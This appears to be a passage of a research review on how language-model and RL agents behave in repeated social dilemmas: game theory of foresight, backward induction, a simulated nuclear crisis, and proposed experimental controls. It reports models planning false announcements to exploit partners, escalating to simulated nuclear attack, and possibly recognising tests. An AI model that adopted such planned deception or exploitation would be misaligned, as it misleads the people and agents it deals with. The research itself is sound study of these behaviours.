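| Tragedy of the Commons: catch fish without exceeding a limit | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: one player must give up a gain | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
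| Public goods: contribute or keep tokens | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets the reward | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Across all these groups, the models had already planned about 79% of their departures. Each model's honesty depended heavily on the game. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in Weakest Link but broke its announcement in 62% of cases in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

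Some agents broke their announcements by cooperating. In the Diner's Dilemma, each player earns 3 if all order cheap food and 2 if all order expensive food, but a lone player who orders expensive food earns 6.80. Llama agents usually announced that they would order expensive food, then ordered cheap food and earned almost 3 each. GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive food and earned 2. Claude agents also earned 2 because they kept ordering expensive food, although they became more honest after the first round, when they mostly stopped promising to order cheap food.

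In the public goods game, three recent models played under the same rules for the same number of rounds, but their contributions moved in different directions. Each agent had 5 tokens, and the amount the agents contributed can be inferred from their earnings. Claude agents contributed nothing in the first round and about 2.1 tokens each in the last. Llama agents' contributions fell from about 2 tokens to 0.4, and GPT-5.2 agents' contributions ended near zero.

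The private plans covered only the current round. An agent that planned to promise cheap food and then order expensive food had thought two steps ahead, from its message to its action, without necessarily considering whether anyone would believe it in the next round. GPT-5.2 made false announcements in the Diner's Dilemma for all ten rounds, even though the others' trust in it was close to the lowest possible score, so its planned lies probably no longer fooled anyone.

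### How far to trust written reasoning

Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produced the action. Their design also makes plans and actions more likely to agree. The agent sees its plan again before the final choice, so it may follow the plan simply because it has just read it. The prompt also has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say, which may suggest to the agent that the two could differ.

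Even so, agents did not always follow their plans. In the three games with only two possible actions, GPT-5.2's final action differed from its planned one in 0.1% of choices in the Diner's Dilemma, 39% in El Farol and 46% in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Changing course can be sensible in El Farol and the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the best action depends on what others do, while ordering expensive food always earns more in a single round of the Diner's Dilemma. A changed action therefore doesn't prove that the plan was insincere, but in some games the written plan was a poor guide to behaviour.

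Explanations of choices are weaker evidence than plans. OpenAI does not show the full reasoning of its o-series models. o1-mini wrote its explanation for free-riding alongside its answer, so the explanation may leave out whatever led to the choice. A model can also defect for short-sighted reasons and then describe the choice in game-theory terms.

A model can write out lookahead without using it, as Chen and colleagues found in their four-in-a-row tournament. It can also look ahead without writing anything down. Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in the Trust Game with 80 rounds of history when it wrote no reasoning, and we cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether it had weighed the future or was cooperating by default.

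## Do agents that see further attack earlier?

Most of the experiments described so far recorded only how often agents attacked, and an agent can attack often without attacking early. Game theory gives some support to the idea that foresight leads to earlier attacks. When players know which round is the last, reasoning backward from it can lead them to defect in the first round. But an agent that looks further ahead may also see a reason to wait.

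### Working back from the last round

Suppose two players play a Prisoner's Dilemma three times, with payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and both know that the third round is the last. In round three, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, and there is no later round in which to punish it, so both defect. In round two, each knows that the other will defect in round three regardless, so cooperating now cannot earn cooperation later, and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round one.

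Game theorists call this backward induction. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves the general result for a game in which a donor can give up some of its own payoff to help someone else. In the last round, helping lowers the donor's payoff and brings nothing back. If all donors will refuse to help in every later round whatever happens now, helping now also brings nothing back. This reasoning rules out helping in every round, back to the first, in a game of any known length.

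A player that reasons through only some of the rounds will defect later. Take a ten-round game in which each player cooperates until its planned first defection, and defects for the rest of the game once either player has defected. The table shows one player's total points for different plans:

| Other player's planned first defection | Defect from round 7 | From round 8 | From round 9 | From round 10 | Never defect first |
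|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| Round 10 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 28 | 27 |
| Round 9 | 26 | 28 | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Round 8 | 26 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 23 |

If the other player will never defect first, the best plan is to defect in round 10. If the other player plans to defect in round 10, the best plan is to start in round 9, and so on. Each extra step of reasoning moves the first defection one round earlier and lowers both players' scores. Two players who defect only in round 10 earn 28 points each, while two who reason back to round 1 and defect from the start earn 10 each.

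Reasoning further ahead than the other player can also be a mistake. A player that defects from round 8 against someone who would have cooperated until round 10 earns 28 points, but would have earned 30 by waiting one more round. The best time to defect depends on how far ahead the other player looks, which a player may not know. *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) models games in which players differ in foresight and are unsure how far ahead their opponents can see.

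*Three steps ahead* analyses which levels of foresight would survive if successful players multiplied. In its version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the length of the game is uncertain, and a player's foresight determines how long before the end it learns which round is the last. Each player has some chance of observing the other's foresight. If that chance is neither too low nor too high, a mixture of players who look one step ahead and players who look three steps ahead is stable, so those with greater foresight do not take over the population. Both types cooperate early in the game.

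Some theorists reject the assumption that players reason back round by round. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), each player follows grim trigger with the same probability at every point in the game, so it cannot single out the last round for defection. Both players following grim trigger throughout is then stable when:

(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R)

H is the number of rounds. With the payoffs above, three rounds are enough. A longer game makes cooperation easier to sustain under this theory, whereas backward induction predicts defection whenever the number of rounds is known.

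### The centipede game

The centipede game makes the timing of defection easier to see, because the first defection ends the game. Two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to defect by taking most of a growing pot. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-turn game in which the pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. A player who takes gets 75% of the pot and the other player gets the rest, so the split is 30 and 10 on the first turn and 180 and 60 on the sixth. If the second player passes on the last turn, both players get nothing in one variant and divide the pot equally in the other.

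On turn six, the second player earns the most by taking 180 points. The first player would then get only 60 by passing on turn five, so it takes 150 instead. By the same reasoning, the first player takes 30 points on turn one because it expects only 20 if it passes. Yet both players would earn more if the game ended on turn three or later.

A player that passes until it can see the end of the game will take earlier as its foresight grows. But a player that takes on turn one may not have reasoned back from turn six. A player that looks only one turn ahead and expects the other to take will also take at once, because 30 points is more than 20.

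Saponara and colleagues asked eight language models what they would do on each turn and calculated the probability that each would take. The models answered without reasoning first. They did not play whole games, so the results give no actual exit times, but GPT-5.4 was almost certain to take from the third turn onwards, so a game between two copies would end by then. GPT-5.1 passed on every turn in the version with an equal final split. In the other version, it became likely to take only in the second half of the game.

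GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B were almost certain to take on most turns. Saponara and colleagues describe this as highly rational, but the first two models passed a comprehension test of the game less than 23% of the time, so their readiness to take is poor evidence of foresight. GPT-5.1's passing doesn't prove that it failed to look ahead either, because it passed even on the last turn, when a player needs no foresight to see that taking earns more than an equal split.

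The researchers could also change when models took, without changing how far the models looked ahead, by giving them profiles of people who cared more or less about others' earnings. On every turn, models with more generous profiles were less likely to take, except on the last turn of the version in which passing left both players with nothing.

### Exploiting a partner too early

Limited foresight can also prevent defection. In *Learning Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998), each player predicts a set number of coming moves, and these predictions must be correct. The player chooses what looks best over that period and ignores anything later. *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) applies a related model to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players' estimates of their next payoffs also vary with their state of mind. Limited foresight can sometimes lead to cooperation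 in every round, and it rules out constant defection, which always remains possible under the folk theorem.

A player with a short horizon may instead attack sooner because it doesn't foresee what it will lose later. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2018) showed this in simulations of a trust game in *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and sends any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return.

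Suppose the investor sends all 20 units each round, and the trustee returns half of the resulting 60 and keeps 30. If the trustee keeps everything once, it gains an extra 30, but the investor sends only 12 units from then on, so the trustee's share falls to 18, a loss of 12 per round. A trustee that looks two rounds ahead weighs the gain of 30 against losses of 24 and keeps everything immediately. A trustee that looks seven rounds ahead expects losses of 84 and waits. It would do best to keep everything in the last round, when the investor can no longer respond.

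Hula and colleagues' simulated trustees behaved similarly. They also disliked unequal results to varying degrees and learned about their partners as they played. Trustees that planned two rounds ahead exploited the investor too early and built much less trust than those that planned seven. When both players strongly disliked inequality, pairs that planned seven rounds ahead cooperated sooner and earned significantly more in total.

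Longer planning delayed a breach of trust in some pairs of agents and made exploitation more effective in others. For almost the whole game, a trustee that planned seven rounds ahead could exploit an investor that planned only two, because it appeared to cooperate for longer. Far-sighted investors also reduced their offers near the end, since they predicted that the trustee might soon stop returning money.

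Planning further ahead made little difference beyond a certain point. Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2017), in *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction*, found that agents planning four rounds ahead behaved much like those planning seven. An investor using backward induction would send nothing from the first round. But in the data they used from 93 pairs of people, investors sent about half their money on average.

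### When the game could end after any round

Players cannot reason back from a last round if they do not know when it will come. If they know the chance that the game ends after each round, though, they can still work out how many more rounds to expect. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied this chance in tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They used the same payoffs as in the ten-round example above, told the models the chance of ending, and instructed them to maximise their total score.

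Each of the main tournaments began with 24 agents, made up of two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Gemini model and an OpenAI model. In each of five phases, every agent played every other, and then the more successful types gained copies while the less successful ones lost them. The older models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini.

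| Models | Chance of ending after each round | Gemini cooperation | OpenAI cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 63% | 81% |
| Older | 25% | 47% | 80% |
| Newer | 10% | 85% | 88% |
| Newer | 25% | 77% | 87% |
| Newer | 75% | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one half. Gemini defected almost every time when the chance of ending was 75%, which fits that calculation, but OpenAI's model cooperated even more than before. The newer models cooperated more than the older ones when the chance of ending was 10% or 25%, the opposite of what one would expect if capability simply made models defect.

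At 75%, Gemini grew from two agents to 16, while OpenAI's model died out by the third phase. Their average scores per move were much closer, at 2.21 and 2.17. Payne and Alloui-Cros designed the selection rule to magnify differences in score, so the population figures make cooperation look like a bigger disadvantage than the scores do. They also ran each tournament only once.

The models explained every move, and two other language models checked a 10% sample of these explanations for references to how long the game might last. The table counts only explanations on which both checkers agreed:

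| Chance of ending | Gemini mentioned the horizon | OpenAI mentioned the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% of 1,077 | 58% of 652 |
| 25% | 55% of 218 | 43% of 129 |
| 75% | 99% of 148 | 30% of 10 |

The last OpenAI figure is just three explanations out of ten. The paper also reports overall rates of about 94% for Gemini and 76% for OpenAI, which are too high to match these counts. At 75%, Gemini and OpenAI differ widely, but the exact rates are uncertain.

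Mentioning the horizon was sometimes associated with more cooperation and sometimes with less. When the game had a 10% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated in 87% of moves when it mentioned the horizon and 85% when it did not. At a 25% chance, it cooperated in 63% of moves when it mentioned the horizon and 82% when it did not. In both settings, OpenAI's model cooperated slightly more when it mentioned the horizon. These are only correlations, but they fit the theory that considering the future can favour cooperation or defection, depending on how long the game is likely to continue.

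The tournaments varied how long the game was likely to last, not how far ahead the models could look. They also provide little evidence about timing within a game, because the chance of another round is the same after every round. Gemini defected from the start when the game was likely to be short, so early defection in this case came from having fewer likely future rounds to gain from.

### Knowing which round is last

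An agent can time its defection for the last round only if it knows when that round will come. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models played 15 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing how many there would be. The average cooperation rate stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. An earlier version of the paper compared this with the constant defection that backward induction predicts. The revised version drops the comparison because that prediction does not apply when players don't know how long the game will last.

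An agent may know which round is last and still not reason back from it. Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models in a public goods game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when they knew the number of rounds. But they did not reduce their contributions in the last round, even when the prompt told them it was the last. Teo concludes that the models responded to the general type of game and did not work out what to do from their position in it.

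The newer models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* also knew that they would play ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds, and its cooperation rate stayed above 54% through round nine, then dropped to zero in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in close to 100% of first rounds and still cooperated in 57% of last rounds. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds.

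Gemini 3 Pro played against scripted strategies, some of which, such as tit-for-tat, never defect first. Against such a partner, the best plan is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, as the first row of the ten-round table shows. The timing of Gemini's defection therefore does not show that it looked only one round back from the end.

GPT-5 Nano's constant defection is equally hard to interpret, because a model would defect from the start whether it reasoned back through all ten rounds or considered only the current one. Foresight cannot explain Claude's cooperation in the last round, when there is no future left to consider. Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may not apply this kind of reasoning to cooperation at all.

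Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied Gemini agents playing a Cournot game, in which companies choose how much to produce and higher total output reduces everyone's profit. If two identical companies both produce 5 units, each earns 25 per round, and neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If both produce 3.75 units, each earns about 28.1.

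Both agents started at an output of 5 units and had cut it to 3.75 by round five. In round nine, one raised its output to 4.5, which earned it about 30.4 and reduced the other's profit to about 25.3. In the final round, an agent produced 5.25 units, the most profitable response to an output of 4.5. Overproducing is defection, not a direct attack, but its timing is what one would expect from agents that have begun to reason backward from the final round.

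Yao and colleagues describe the agents' concern for each other as declining in proportion to the rounds remaining, but their measurements suggest a later and sharper drop. A proportional decline would put the weight on the other agent's profit at around 0.5 in round five and no more than 0.2 in round nine. The weights they calculated from the agents' choices were 1 in round five and 0.6 in round nine.

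The information in the prompt also affected how agents played. Agents that had to maximise profit for the current round alone moved to the uncooperative outcome. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, agents switched unpredictably between short-term and long-term play. In another game, agents bid for shares of a resource and learned to keep their bids low, but their prompt had included the benefits of low bids and an instruction to punish exploitation. The researchers do not report an endgame effect for that game.

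### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

Defection in these games reduces the other player's points or profit. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied timing in a simulation where agents could launch nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline. On each turn, both leaders chose from a list of actions that Payne scored for severity. Using tactical nuclear weapons scored 450 or more, threatening a strategic nuclear strike scored 850, and all-out nuclear war scored 1,000.

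GPT-5.2's results changed most between the two kinds of game. Its median peak score rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both kinds of game, but it won all six of its open-ended games and only two of its six with a deadline.

The same GPT-5.2 model played the games with and without deadlines, so greater capability cannot explain the change. The deadline gave the model information and also made losing by a certain turn final. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival. Those scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not be the whole cause.

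A deadline did not always make attacks come earlier. Of the 12 games with a deadline, half ended more than two turns before it and half within two turns of it. These games lasted 11.1 turns on average, compared with 21.6 for open-ended games, but they also had less time to run, since one scenario allowed only 12 turns.

In one of the late attacks, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, just before the deadline. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to represent an accident, and it turned this campaign into all-out war. The timing resembles that of a trustee that builds trust until the last round and then breaks it, but Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 intended to exploit its reputation.

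Payne also measured how accurately the models predicted their opponents' next actions. In open-ended games, Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. When each model played a copy of itself, Gemini, the least accurate, turned to nuclear escalation first, on turn 1. Claude, the most accurate, did so on turn 4, before GPT-5.2 on turn 6. There was only one such game per model, so the order could easily be due to chance. The predictions also covered only one turn ahead.

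## Which controls would separate capability from the design of the game?

None of the experiments described so far both varied foresight and capability separately in a game with an attack action and recorded when agents first attacked. The earlier apple game would suit such an experiment because we can calculate, with simple arithmetic, how a far-sighted agent should behave under each set of rules.

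### Varying patience, depth and capacity separately

In Gathering, a single network has to learn both how to attack and whether attacking is worthwhile, so changing any setting can affect both. Researchers could instead train a network on two skills, collecting apples and hitting a rival, and have a separate planner choose between them. The planner would run an exact copy of the game forward, add up the discounted rewards for each option, and attack if attacking gave a higher total than collecting peacefully. Researchers could then set the discount factor γ and the planning depth in the planner, and set capacity through the size of the network.

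Suppose an attack takes 5 steps and removes the rival for 25, after which the two players fight for the rest of the game. With the same payoffs as before, the planner would expect an attack to gain or lose this many apples:

| γ | Looks 5 steps ahead | Looks 40 steps ahead | Looks 200 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −1.7 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 0.95 | −2.3 | +3.0 | +2.5 |
| 0.99 | −2.5 | +6.7 | −4.0 |

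Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the estimated value of attacking for an agent that plans 40 steps ahead, but decreases it for one that plans 200 steps ahead, because only the longer plan includes most of the fighting. A researcher who compared only the least far-sighted agent (γ = 0.80, 5 steps) with the most far-sighted (γ = 0.99, 200 steps) would find that neither attacks, and might conclude that foresight makes no difference.

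An interaction occurs when the effect of one setting depends on another. Researchers can find interactions with a factorial design, which tests every combination of settings. Three values of γ, three depths and two network sizes make 18 kinds of agent.

The planner should compare total rewards, because averaging them over the horizon can make deeper planners choose more randomly. It should also compare attacking now with not attacking at all, because a planner that can schedule an attack for later may never attack. At γ = 0.99 and a depth of 40, attacking now is worth 6.7 apples, but attacking in ten steps seems to be worth 7.3, because the fighting then falls beyond the horizon. At the next step the planner faces the same choice and postpones the attack again.

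*Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026) gives an example of an interaction between planning horizon and model size, though it measured winning and not aggression. It tested each of four sizes of the language model Qwen3 at planning horizons of 1, 5 and 10 steps. Going from the shortest horizon to the longest raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 33% to 54%, but the smallest model won less than 1% of the time at every horizon. The average across all four models rose from 18% to 31%, which doesn't show that the smallest model failed to benefit.

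### Making attack and cooperation equally hard

A larger network may attack more only because it aims better, which is how Leibo and colleagues explained why network size had opposite effects in Gathering and Wolfpack. To remove this explanation, researchers could add a version of the game with automatic aiming. These invented results show how often agents might attack a rival that never retaliates, as a share of their opportunities:

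| Agent | Ordinary aiming | Automatic aiming |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.80, small network | 10% | 12% |
| γ = 0.80, large network | 12% | 12% |
| γ = 0.99, small network | 14% | 48% |
| γ = 0.99, large network | 50% | 50% |

With ordinary aiming, the most capable agent attacks five times as often as the least capable. Greater patience alone raises the attack rate by only 4 percentage points and a larger network alone raises it by 2, so the large increase requires both. The results with automatic aiming explain why, because they show that the small, patient network already had an incentive to attack but missed too often for attacking to be worthwhile.

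Researchers should also make peaceful play easier, for example by guiding each agent to the nearest apple. Otherwise agents might attack in the automatic version just because attacking had become easier to learn than peaceful play.

### Firing for no gain

Leibo and colleagues' agents still made some random choices at the end of training, and those alone would produce about 12 aimless shots in a 1,000-step game, the first after 80 steps on average. Researchers can turn off random actions during testing, but a poorly trained network may still fire aimlessly.

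Researchers could measure this aimless firing by giving agents a beam that does nothing. If patient agents fire a harmless beam as often as a real one, they are not firing to get more apples later. The same control works for language models, which might choose an action because its name sounds important.

Another version would keep the real beam but give each player a private supply of apples, so that removing the rival brings no extra food. An agent might still fire to avoid being shot. Taking away the rival's beam would remove that reason too, so an agent that kept firing must have some other motive or have misunderstood the game.

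In a matrix game, researchers can vary greed and fear by changing the payoffs. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixes the reward for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0. It sets the temptation payoff to 1 + D_g and the sucker's payoff to −D_r, so D_g is the strength of greed and D_r the strength of fear. It varies both from 0 to 1. A full test would also need negative values, to include the Stag Hunt and Chicken.

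A version of the game in which agents have no reason to attack is useful only alongside one in which they do. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) found no free-riders, but acknowledges that this was already predictable from the structure of its environment, where no agent's behaviour could affect another's outcome. A researcher who tested only private apples could make the same mistake and report that the agents were peaceful by nature.

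### Varying scarcity and removal time

A single set of rules can make any agent look aggressive or peaceful, so researchers should vary how quickly apples grow back and how long a player stays out after being hit. They should also calculate beforehand which agents should attack in each version.

If foresight causes the attacks, they should match the earlier calculation. For example, an agent with γ = 0.99 and no limit on its planning depth should attack a rival that will fight for the rest of the game only if a hit removes that rival for at least 39 steps. An agent that attacks equally often whether the removal is shorter or longer than that is not responding to the future consequences of attacking, however capable it is.

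Changing the rules can also change the kind of dilemma, so researchers need to recheck the payoffs after each change. They can use a Schelling diagram, which plots the average rewards of cooperators and defectors against the number of other players who cooperate. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes these diagrams for nine games. In its three versions of Commons Harvest, an agent did better by cooperating when everyone else did. In a related harvesting game in *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), defecting earned more however many others cooperated. The games and agents differed in several ways, but the results show that two apple-picking games can have different incentives.

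### Scripted opponents

In self-play, a more capable agent also faces a more capable rival. The agent may attack more because its rival is dangerous, or less because both have learned to avoid a fight. Scripted opponents remove this ambiguity by behaving the same way towards every agent.

At a minimum, the experiment needs a rival that never fires, one that retaliates after each hit, and one that attacks first. A far-sighted agent should attack the rival that never fires more readily than the one that retaliates. *ConventionPlay* (2026) used scripted partners in a game about matching actions. Some always chose the same action, while others played a default action until their partner played one they could copy, then copied it for the rest of the game. Researchers can calculate the best response to such simple scripts exactly.

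Self-play is still worth including because agents can behave differently depending on who they play with. In *OpenSocialJax*, five agents share an orchard where apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby. Teams of five Claude Opus 5.5 agents kept the orchard alive much longer than teams of any other model. When one Claude agent played with four other models, the orchard died as quickly as it did without Claude. The Claude agent stopped leaving apples to regrow and wrote in one of its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others".

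### Known and random endings

An agent that knows when the game will end can attack too late for the rival to retaliate. In the apple example, the best moment is 30 steps before the end. The rival is then away until the game ends, and the attacker gains 10 apples if every step counts equally.

Researchers should run some games with a known last step and others that might end after any step. A burst of attacks about 30 steps before a known end would be good evidence of foresight, especially if it disappeared when the end was random. If agents attack at the same times in both versions, the known ending is not the reason for the attacks.

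A random ending also acts as extra discounting. A 99% chance of continuing after each step cuts the horizon of an agent with γ = 0.99 from about 100 steps to 50. To compare the two kinds of ending fairly, researchers would have to raise γ in the random version or make the chance of ending very small.

### Wording and option order

Language models can respond to the description of a game as well as to its rules. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, adding a sentence that called the simulation a game lowered GPT-4o's attack rate, although the payoffs stayed the same. Researchers should run the same game in two versions, one with warlike wording such as "attack" and "enemy" and one with neutral wording such as "press the blue button" and "other player".

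In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of framing on a much larger scale. They wrote 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, such as an arms race in autonomous weapons, and based each on one of six simple games. They tested 15 models, usually by having two copies of a model play each other for a single round. When the scenarios described the stakes in words, both copies cooperated in 47% of Prisoner's Dilemmas.

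Adding numerical payoffs to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken scenarios made models act more selfishly. They reached a stable outcome (a Nash equilibrium) 7.7 percentage points more often and the best outcome for the group 10.6 points less often. With the story removed and only the payoffs left, models defected, which is the Nash equilibrium, in 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. The numbers may have made the incentives clearer and also made the situation seem more like a game, so swapping one set of labels for another would better isolate the effect of wording.

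Adding payoffs to the prompt lowered group-friendly choices by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 family and several other models, but hardly affected Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. A ranking of models by aggression could therefore depend on whether the prompt includes payoffs, even if every model receives the same prompt.

The order of the options should also change at random from game to game. In 180 coordination scenarios, two copies of a model had to choose the same option without communicating. They succeeded 85% of the time, but the rate fell by 10.5 percentage points when Cobben and colleagues randomised the order of the options. Some of the apparent coordination had come from both copies choosing the first option. In an attack experiment, a model with this habit would look aggressive if "attack" were listed first.

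Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. Another model read the written reasoning of ten of the tested models. It found signs in only 0.34% of samples that a model had recognised the test and changed its behaviour. This low rate is reassuring, but a model could suspect a test without writing that down.

### Checking that agents understand the rules

An agent might attack because it thinks a hit earns points, or hold back because it does not know that a hit removes the rival. Before play, researchers can ask a language model what each action does and have it predict the next few states of the game. For a trained network, they can set up situations with an obvious best action and check whether the network chooses it.

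GT-HarmBench includes 28 scenarios in which the same choice is best for each player and for the group. Thirteen of the 15 models made that choice every time, and the other two made it 96% of the time. So their failures in other games probably did not come from an inability to read the scenarios or give a valid answer. But choosing an option that is best for everyone is much easier than following a game over many steps.

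The check should use the same wording as the experiment. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested how well models predicted a game's state several steps ahead. Every model scored lower when the researchers disguised the game's wording, and for the two best models this drop grew as they predicted further ahead. A model could therefore pass a check in ordinary language and still misunderstand a version with neutral or invented names.

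An agent can know the rules and still not use them. By the last trial in *OpenSocialJax*, GPT-6 Sol knew 78% of the hidden apple values and Claude Opus 5.5 knew 76%, yet Claude took 72% of its apples at their most valuable stage and GPT-6 Sol only 52%. A rules quiz can therefore rule out ignorance as an explanation for an agent's behaviour without showing that the agent plans with what it knows.

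### Measuring foresight without a rival

Researchers can measure foresight directly by giving an agent a task with a delayed reward and no opponent to attack. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) describes a minimal test with two actions. One looks better at first but leads to no reward, while the other leads to a large reward at the next step, so an agent that looks one step beyond its choice does better than one that chooses by first appearances. Delaying the reward by more steps would show how far ahead an agent can look.

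The apple game allows a closer match. Give a lone player a gate that takes 5 steps to open and then doubles its harvest from 0.5 to 1 apple per step for 25 steps. The costs and benefits are the same as those of attacking a rival that never retaliates. Comparing the two choices separates foresight from willingness to attack:

| Agent | Attacks the rival | Leaves the rival alone |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the gate | Foresight could explain the attack | It can plan far enough to attack but holds back |
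| Leaves the gate shut | Something other than foresight probably explains the attack | It may lack the foresight to attack |

Researchers can also estimate an agent's patience from its choices. Suppose the agent can give up one apple now to receive two later. With γ = 0.9 it should accept a delay of up to 6 steps, and with γ = 0.99 a delay of up to 68. If a language model accepts long delays in this task but not when choosing between sums of money, its choices in the task better predict how it will play.

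The accuracy of the agent's predictions needs a separate measure. Before each decision, the agent could predict what its rival will do over the next 10, 30 and 100 steps if it attacks and if it does not. Researchers can then compare the prediction for the option it chooses with what the rival does. If the rival is scripted, they can also replay the game with the other option and check both predictions.

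### Side effects of changing the agent

In an agent that learns by trial and error, changing γ also changes how hard the game is to learn. With a higher γ, the agent's network has to learn larger values that depend on events further in the future, so it may play less well after the same amount of training. A low attack rate could therefore mean either that the agent has learned not to attack or that it has not yet learned how attacks lead to reward.

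Researchers could train each agent until it stops improving, then test it alone to see how efficiently it collects apples. In a small version of the game with a scripted rival, they could also calculate the best policy for each γ and compare it with the network's policy. The separate planner's skills are trained without γ, so changing γ would not change those skills. But the planner cannot show whether an agent would discover the value of attacking on its own, so the full experiment needs both kinds of agent.

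Comparing commercial language models changes even more variables at once. In GT-HarmBench, the small Llama 3.2 3B reached the best outcome for the group in 72% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 63% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 35%. Cobben and colleagues found no consistent relationship between capability and these scores. Results tended to cluster by company, so differences in training, including safety training, may matter more than capability. A better comparison would use several sizes of one open-weight model, all trained the same way.

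Open weights also make it easier to repeat an experiment. Providers withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro before Cobben and colleagues could run their repeat tests. Reasoning settings can also differ between models. *OpenSocialJax* ran Claude Opus 5.5 at a medium reasoning setting but turned reasoning off for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which often reasoned at excessive length. This could partly explain the difference between their results.

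Giving one model more time to reason keeps its training the same, but it may not make the model look further ahead. When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B in their four-in-a-row tournament, it considered more moves and won more often. They also tested which parts of the written reasoning affected the choice of move in three models. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the discussion of the move and its immediate result lowered that rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well lowered the rate by at most another 2.1 percentage points, so the models had hardly used the lookahead.

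Reasoning length is an even weaker measure. *Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan Game?* (2025) defines planning depth as the number of steps a model generates per move, and reports more than 250 steps for some of Llama-3.3-70B's moves. A model that repeated itself would score higher on this measure without planning any further ahead.

Measurements of a model's internal activity can also mislead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity before it began to reason could predict how long its reasoning would be. The predictions seemed to work for two tasks, but in both, the length of the reasoning depended on the length of the question, which the model could already see.

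Researchers could vary a language model's planning depth more directly by doing the lookahead for it. They could run the game forward and give the model a summary of what would happen over the next 5, 40 or 200 steps if it attacked or held back. Keeping the summaries the same length would prevent the amount of text from affecting the result.

### Recording when and how often agents attack

The time of the first attack is hard to average because some games end without one. Suppose agent A first attacks at step 400 in all ten of its games, while agent B first attacks at step 100 in two games and never attacks in the other eight. Averaging only the games with an attack would make B seem quicker to attack, although it was peaceful in most of its games.

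Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, handles this correctly. At each step when an attack occurs, researchers count the games that were still running and peaceful just before it, and calculate the share that stay peaceful. Multiplying these shares up to a given step gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability that an agent has not attacked by then.

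For example, suppose agents attack in two of ten games at step 100, leaving 80% peaceful. Three more games end at step 200 without an attack. At step 300, an agent attacks in one of the five games still running, so 80% of those stay peaceful. The estimated chance of getting through step 300 without an attack is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Counting seven peaceful games out of ten would give 70%, which wrongly assumes that the three games that ended at step 200 would have stayed peaceful.

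The method assumes that a game's ending is unrelated to how likely the agent was to attack. A random ending meets this condition. In *OpenSocialJax*, however, a trial stops early if the agents eat every apple, and agents that do so may also be more likely to attack. Researchers could keep such games running after the food is gone, or analyse the two kinds of ending separately.

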